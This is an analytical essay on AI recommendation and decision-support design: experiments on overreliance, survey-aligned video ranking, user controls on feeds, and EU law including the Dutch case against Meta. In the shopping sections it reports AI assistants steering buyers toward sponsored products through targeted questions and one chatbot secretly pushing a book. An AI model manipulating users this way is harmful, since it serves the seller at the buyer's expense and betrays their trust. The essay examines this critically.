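Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. On meals where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no assistant. Overall performance didn't improve, apparently because people also made less use of good advice. If the rates in the table held for any assistant, showing the advice immediately would be better when the assistant was right more than about 80% of the time, and cognitive forcing would be better below that. Small errors in the averages would move this threshold a lot.

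Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it, but their evidence is mixed. People found the cognitive forcing designs more complex. But when asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave these designs an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for immediate advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the assistant more did worse when it was wrong, but this correlation could simply mean that people who trust an assistant follow it.

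The researchers also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the advice was wrong, these people completed the whole task correctly 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the right ingredient, so the advantage seems limited to the harder part of the task.

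More friction isn't always better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Answering both kinds of question may have been no help or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred might pick the less effective one.

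### Evidence without a verdict

Le and colleagues tested Miller's proposal more directly. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, also without a prediction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better.

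| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with correct predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on every option | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People made the best decisions when they saw evidence on every option, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. Showing only the evidence for the prediction, without the prediction itself, worked badly. People's written comments in a follow-up suggest that they found the evidence hard to interpret without knowing which price it supported, and relied on their own knowledge of houses instead.

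However, the researchers chose houses so that half of the model's predictions were wrong, which favours any design that makes people rely less on the model. If the model were right 90 times in 100 and people otherwise behaved the same way, those who saw evidence on every option would follow about two fewer wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction, but would reject about six more correct ones. The design also can't protect people from misleading evidence. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw that evidence chose medium.

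*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the framework. 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. They could earn up to £6 extra for more accurate answers. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.25.

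| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The evidence-on-request group, which came closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst score, and the recommendation-only group had the best. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates, but the extra time was not. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence looked at both sides every time. When participants described how they had decided, those with no help mentioned about three facts on average, while those in the other groups mentioned two or fewer. So evidence from a machine may also lead people to think less for themselves.

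The results may differ because the model in Kornowicz's study was right about three-quarters of the time, while the one in the house experiment was right half the time. Withholding a verdict helps more when the verdict is often wrong. The tasks and displays also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

A more recent trial suggests that accuracy alone may miss some effects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. An AI system that was right 70% of the time gave some of them a recommendation, either alone or with extra information. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the researchers also measured how much evidence people needed before they would say yes:

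$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H)+Z(F)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the share of real themes a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones they accept, and $Z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts half of the real themes and 5% of the false ones has a $c$ of 0.82. Someone who leans towards neither yes nor no would score zero.

People with no help were cautious, with a $c$ of about 1.16. The three designs that included a recommendation lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no change. Knowing more about the task didn't protect people from the shift. The recommendations moved people closer to neutral without reducing their accuracy, though Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. The effects of a plain recommendation and of evidence alone also differed by only 0.10, so the contrast between designs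 is weaker than it sounds. If the result carries over to shopping, a recommendation would make people more willing to say yes to a product, which would benefit the seller whether or not it benefited the buyer.

### Helping people compare products

These trials used meals, houses, incomes and word puzzles because researchers can score the answers. Shopping is harder to study because the best product depends on the buyer. Comparison aids have done well in some tasks like those in the trials. Miller cites a 2013 study by Pfaff and colleagues in which people decided faster and more accurately with displays that let them explore and compare their options. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment in which a shortlist of likely answers helped people classify images more accurately.

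A single recommendation is often a poor guide. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) tested whether language models could pick the laptop that the researchers treated as the right answer from a list of five. Four models, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude Opus, did so in 51% to 61% of cases when they saw the buyer's request, and in 15% to 28% when asked for the best laptop in general. But a simple ranking rule that ignored the request picked the right laptop 64% of the time, so the models' scores may partly reflect clues unrelated to the buyer. A buyer might also have been just as happy with another laptop on the list. Still, the models missed the researchers' answer in 39% to 49% of cases even when they saw the request, which is a reason to compare their recommendations with alternatives.

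A chatbot can provide the comparison if the user asks. In the flight experiment by Maier and colleagues, asking for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. A shopping assistant could also ask the buyer questions, but that gives it another way to steer the buyer's choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. The model that made the final selection chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when the assistant asked a neutral question, and 70% of the time when it asked a question targeted to favour that product. The sponsored product wasn't the best choice in 24 of the cases, and the targeted question led to a worse outcome in half of those.

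In the laptop example, an assistant paid to sell A could ask only about video editing. The student would answer truthfully, and recommending A would make sense given the answer. In all 20 of the simulated conversations sampled, the recommendation was likewise consistent with the shopper's answers, but the assistant had failed to cover the trade-offs between the products. Asking questions therefore protects people only if the questions also cover the sponsored product's weaknesses.

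### Ranking by what people say they want

A feed or video service makes thousands of small choices for each user, so it can't present the arguments for and against every clip. It could instead change its ranking objective to promote what people say they value as well as what they click.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe an attempt at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou to align recommendations with the satisfaction viewers report. The app sometimes asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half the video. Because it interrupts people, the app shows it on only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, which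 gives at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

With so few answers, the much larger record of clicks and watch time would drown them out in ordinary training. The team therefore added a small separate part to the model that learns from the survey. It compares pairs of videos with different answers, and for each pair its training error is

$$-\log\sigma(s_{+}-s_{-}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

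where $s_{+}$ is the score of the video with the better answer and $s_{-}$ is the score of the other. If the better video scores one point higher, the error is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the error is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. A further step nudges the main ranking towards what this part has learned. The main ranking still learns from behaviour, and in the team's tests, giving the survey too much weight made the results worse.

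In a seven-day live test on about 5% of traffic, the share of "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both, and people forwarded about 2% more videos. These changes are small, but a company this large would consider them worthwhile.

It is less clear that the system now serves people's considered wishes. The survey records how someone feels about a video while watching it, and they may feel differently afterwards about the whole evening. Very few people answer, and those who do may not be typical. The team validated the survey by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more with a video, so it is less surprising that optimising for the answers increased engagement.

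Companies can use the word "satisfaction" loosely, as a later test shows. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a method for correcting bias in the satisfaction labels used for training. In another seven-day test on a short-video platform, the method improved every reported measure, even when added to the Kuaishou survey system. But these "user satisfaction metrics" were all records of behaviour: retention, time spent, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments.

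Smaller services may struggle to collect enough survey answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research news recommender whose developers kept its weekly surveys short by asking one question for each thing they wanted to measure. Very few readers answered, and the team was considering offering a reward.

Another option is to ask people about their goals in advance. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), users were interviewed about what they wanted and then given a feed based on their answers. Of these users, 48% preferred their feed to a baseline, 29% preferred the baseline despite having described what they wanted, and the rest had no preference. Users who filled in a structured form instead were almost evenly split, with 33% preferring their own feed and 28% the baseline. An interview may help people express wishes they wouldn't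 think to enter in a form.

A feed built around people's goals can be very different from one that maximises engagement. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants said they wanted reliable news, and the feeds they built overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than a random selection did, although they were choosing for an invented person. Their feeds contained about as much material from across the political divide.

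### Effort, time and revenue

The most common objection to these designs is that people don't want the extra work. The audience that overwhelmingly preferred Prudence was answering a hypothetical question, and more than a third of the people in Kornowicz's experiment who could request evidence didn't consistently do so, even with money at stake. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, 2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions, one that made recommendations and one that built on the reasons people gave for their own plans. The assistant that built on people's reasons fitted better with their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Someone who doesn't know what to consider may need those ideas more than help with their own.

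Good recommendations can also save time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 29 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 49 seconds with evidence alone, and were about equally accurate. Kornowicz found a gap of 10 to 15 seconds. Le and colleagues found none, but their comparison group also had evidence to read, so their result doesn't show how much time a plain recommendation would have saved.

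Companies may also fear losing revenue. The Kuaishou test is mildly reassuring, because watch time rose along with reported satisfaction. But the test made only a modest change, adding survey answers to engagement data, and it ran for a week, which is too short to show whether people eventually use the service less. The experiment by Stray and colleagues ran for six months and tested larger changes, though its rankings aimed to reduce hostility and didn't use people's stated goals. On average, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. The X result suggests a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise even the time people spend there.

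However, an index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations under the new rankings. Most of the fall came from inserting news and from posts that challenged political stereotypes. Promoting constructive posts and demoting hostile ones had no clear effect on the index. Inserting news did reduce polarisation, so a design can help with one goal and still make the service less pleasant.

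None of these tests reported revenue, and time spent is an imperfect substitute for it. A video service could show the same number of advertisements around more satisfying videos. A shop that earns a commission on one laptop has more to lose from an honest comparison, which works partly by sending some buyers to a different laptop. Lost revenue is therefore a much stronger objection to neutral comparisons in shops than to surveys on video apps.

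### When a plain recommendation is better

A recommendation can be most useful when decisions are urgent. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians had to decide under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Without AI, they were right about 55% of the time. With a display that organised the patient's information and then gave a recommendation, they were right about two-thirds of the time, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Displaying the information alone produced a smaller improvement that could be due to chance. The experiment couldn't establish that adding the recommendation was better than showing the information alone. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

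The timing of the recommendation may have helped. It appeared at the end of each case, when many of the clinicians had already chosen an answer, so it served as a check. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing an incorrect one. Some still disliked the recommendations, and worried that colleagues or courts might hold it against them if they ignored one. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the recommendation before making an initial decision.

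Plain recommendations also suit small, frequent choices that are easy to reverse. Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. He accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. An extra 20 seconds on each of four films would use up most or all of the time a typical Netflix member spends choosing, and someone who picks a dull film can stop watching it.

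The case for a plain recommendation is strongest when the system is accurate and its operator wants what the user wants. The algorithm in Bohren and colleagues' quiz markets met both conditions. A shopping assistant working for the seller could predict just as accurately what each buyer would like and still recommend something else.

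## What happens when users are given controls: platform settings and legal rights

Someone who dislikes what a recommender shows them can try to correct it. On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt in which users can add or remove interests in their own words, as Hutchinson reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). A language model interprets the request. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, according to Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*

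Instagram shows users a list of topics it predicts they like and lets them edit it. Social Media Today reports that the company first tested this for short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed. TikTok lets users turn topics up or down and filter out keywords, but says its topic controls don't remove a subject completely. Instagram users can also reset their recommendations, though the software immediately starts learning from their behaviour again. Facebook and Instagram both offer a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts.

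### When an instruction conflicts with behaviour

In its ranking, Facebook combines users' written instructions with the signals it already has about them, so their later behaviour can outweigh a request.

Suppose a feed predicts a 60% chance that a user will watch a disaster video and a 50% chance that they will watch a cooking video. The user asks for fewer disasters, and the system subtracts 0.20 from the score of every disaster video. Cooking now ranks first, by 0.50 to 0.40. Then a nearby town floods, the user watches several reports about it, and the prediction for disaster videos rises to 75%. Their score is now 0.55, so they return to the top of the feed even though the user never withdrew the request.

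These numbers are invented, because platforms rarely publish the real ones. Since February 2026, Threads, Meta's rival to X, has had a feature called Dear Algo that lets users post a public request to see more or less of something for three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta didn't disclose how much weight each request gets or how the system handles conflicting ones.

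Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that a request to pause or remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one article about a flood shouldn't cancel a request to pause disaster content. A strict rule can also cause harm, since software that misjudges what counts as a disaster video could hide a flood warning. Trattner would let a milder request to "show less" adapt to later behaviour, as long as the platform explains that it will.

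Kleinberg and colleagues model people as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, which gives a reason to favour lasting instructions. People usually write an instruction when they are thinking about what they want, while much of their viewing is impulsive. A system that lets viewing override the instruction therefore puts their impulses ahead of their considered preferences.

### Whether "not interested" works

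In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation published an audit of YouTube's controls, using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. A browser extension added a button for rejecting videos. For some volunteers, pressing it sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "not interested", and for a control group it sent nothing. Compared with the control group, "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

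In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts and found a much stronger effect on TikTok. They first simulated interest in a topic by searching for it, watching 25 of the results and then watching every video about it among the next 200 in the feed. After this training, sports betting made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. They then copied the trained account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could treat accounts with the same history differently.

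In a test on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested". The last figure was indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history. The accounts that used the "not interested" button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so TikTok received two conflicting signals and evidently gave more weight to the button.

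The researchers then ran 15 larger trials on three topics. In 10 of them, the button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and began watching the topic again, while matching accounts kept objecting. The table shows how often the accounts that resumed watching went on to receive significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Had skipped the videos | Had pressed "not interested" |
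|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 trials | 2 of 5 trials |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 trials | 2 of 5 trials |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 trials | 1 of 5 trials |

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, so a relapse isn't always a fault. It is more worrying for someone who is trying to give up gambling and has one weak evening. Betting videos returned least often, possibly because they are rare and an account that had got rid of them had few chances to watch one again.

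The two audits used the buttons differently, so the gap between their results doesn't show that TikTok respects its users more than YouTube does. In the TikTok audit, automated accounts rejected every video they recognised as being on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do. In the YouTube audit, Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose to, and Mozilla measured how many similar videos they saw afterwards. The TikTok audit therefore shows what the button can do for a very persistent user, while the YouTube audit is a better guide to what ordinary users got from a similar button in 2022.

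### How many people change a setting

TikTok told EU regulators that 2,619,937 of its EU users had set keyword filters by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) complain in *Measuring Risk* that this figure is impossible to interpret without more detail. TikTok had 178 million EU users in early 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That would put the share who had set a filter at roughly 1.5%, though the two figures are from different dates.

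Documents from American lawsuits suggest that other tools are just as unpopular. Chapman and Steinberg report that often fewer than 2% of minors used features such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use a break reminder they had to switch on themselves. These tools limit time and don't change what the software recommends. Most of the documents come from the plaintiffs, who chose which ones to highlight.

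People may leave the settings alone because they like their feed, don't know the settings exist, or doubt that changing them will help. In a 2024 poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and 9% were opposed, according to the campaign group People v. Big Tech. The group commissioned the poll, and respondents could agree with the proposal without giving anything up. Still, the result makes it unlikely that nearly everyone who leaves the settings alone is content with them.

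People are probably much more likely to use a control that is easy to find. TikTok puts "not interested" in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. X puts its chronological feed in a tab at the top of the screen, and 24% of the Americans whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 were already using it. These paid survey participants may have been unusually interested in such settings, but the share is far above 2%.

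Companies have a financial reason to make controls weak or hard to find. Chapman and Steinberg describe internal messages in which a TikTok executive said the company could accept it if screen-time tools for minors and excessive users cut time spent by 5% (12 minutes for a teenager who spends four hours a day on the app). The company then tracked the tools against that limit. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New Your Algorithm Controls for U.S. Reels Users* reports that Meta sees Instagram's topic controls mainly as reassurance for people, who like having the controls even if they seldom use them.

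### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users a legal right to some control over recommendations. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, including why some matter more than others. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them easily in the part of the service where the content appears.

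Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) gives chronological order as an example. A list of the most popular posts would also qualify.

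These duties leave companies a lot of discretion. Article 27 doesn't require numerical weights, so a shop that ranked products partly by profit might have to mention profit but wouldn't have to say how much relevance it gave up for an extra euro. Article 38 requires companies to offer an option but doesn't require them to make it the default. Trattner points out that neither article gives users a general right to reset their recommendations. Neither article applies to Netflix, because the DSA covers platforms that carry material from their users.

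The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets and feedback buttons with quick and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms comply with the law.

### The Dutch case against Meta

A right to choose a feed does little for users if the app doesn't save their choice. In April 2025, the digital rights network EDRi took part in a complaint to the Irish regulator about Meta's feed options (EDRi, 2025). In September, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam, arguing that Facebook and Instagram made the non-profiled feed hard to find and switched users back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section.

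On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam found Meta in breach of the DSA for failing to preserve users' choices (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The judges said that repeatedly asking people to choose led to "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). They gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach and keep it on until the user changed it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

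Bits of Freedom had asked for a quick ruling because of the Dutch election on 29 October. Meta said the changes affected the core of its systems and needed approval from Apple and Google. The day before the election, the Court of Appeal of Amsterdam (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December, so people voted with the old design still in place.

Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, except for about 4% of users, whom it kept on the old version until mid-March while it looked for technical faults. On 10 March, the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because it considered the earlier maximum too small an incentive (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2026). At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum in 100 days instead of 50.

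The appeal court didn't decide whether the old design broke the law, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point and planned to raise them in full proceedings. According to Reuters, a Meta spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with the DSA. Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now appeared to be following all the orders, though the two sides still disagreed whether it had done so on time.

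The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, had not yet officially explained how easy a switch has to be. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA for addictive design, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the highly personalised recommender among the features at fault. It reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram in July, and neither finding is a final decision.

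### Rules on manipulation and addictive design

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if this seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way.

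The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most of the steering in this field. A chatbot that secretly pushed a $7 book, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, may well be manipulative, but the buyer loses a few dollars at most. A chatbot that steered someone with money troubles toward a payday loan would be a stronger case. The ban is also a poor fit for a feed that shifts someone's tastes slightly each day, because no single decision does much harm and it would be very hard to prove that the feed caused the change.

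The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would blacklist certain dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure people, and let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal isn't law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

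In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) think the proposal puts many valuable ideas into legal language but question whether it will protect people effectively. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Evidence that few people change their settings supports that objection, at least where users have to find a switch to be protected.

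Users in China have had a comparable right since March 2022. The country's rules on algorithmic recommendation require services to offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Services must also let users choose or delete the labels used to target them. This gives users finer control than Article 38 does, because someone could delete "gambling" and keep the rest of their profile.

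### How much a right to choose protects people

If 2% of users reject a topic with a button that removes 84% of it, as TikTok's did in the cooking test, exposure to that topic across all users falls by only about 1.7%. A change to the default ranking that cut everyone's exposure by 10% would reduce it nearly six times as much. The average understates the button's value if the people who use it are the ones who most need it, such as recovering gamblers. But some of the people who need it most may be the least likely to look for it.

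A right to choose is most useful to people who already know what they want to change. It helps people much less if their tastes are shifting without their noticing, because they have no reason to open the settings. The option that European law guarantees turns off personalisation altogether, even for someone who only wants fewer betting videos. In the X and Meta experiments, switching the algorithm off had little effect on political attitudes.

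Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. But defaults have their own problem, since a regulator or company that chooses them is deciding what is good for everyone. A platform could partly avoid this problem by asking every user which feed they want, giving the options equal prominence and keeping the answer until the user changes it. This would reach people who never look for a setting, but it would protect their judgement only in part because it wouldn't tell them how a feed might affect them.

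Meta may already have data on the effect of easier access on use of the non-profiled feed. Between January and mid-March 2026, most Dutch users had the new switch while about 4% still had the old design. If Meta chose that 4% at random, it could compare how many people in each group used the non-profiled feed, and how many were still using it weeks later. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research that would include how often people use such options.
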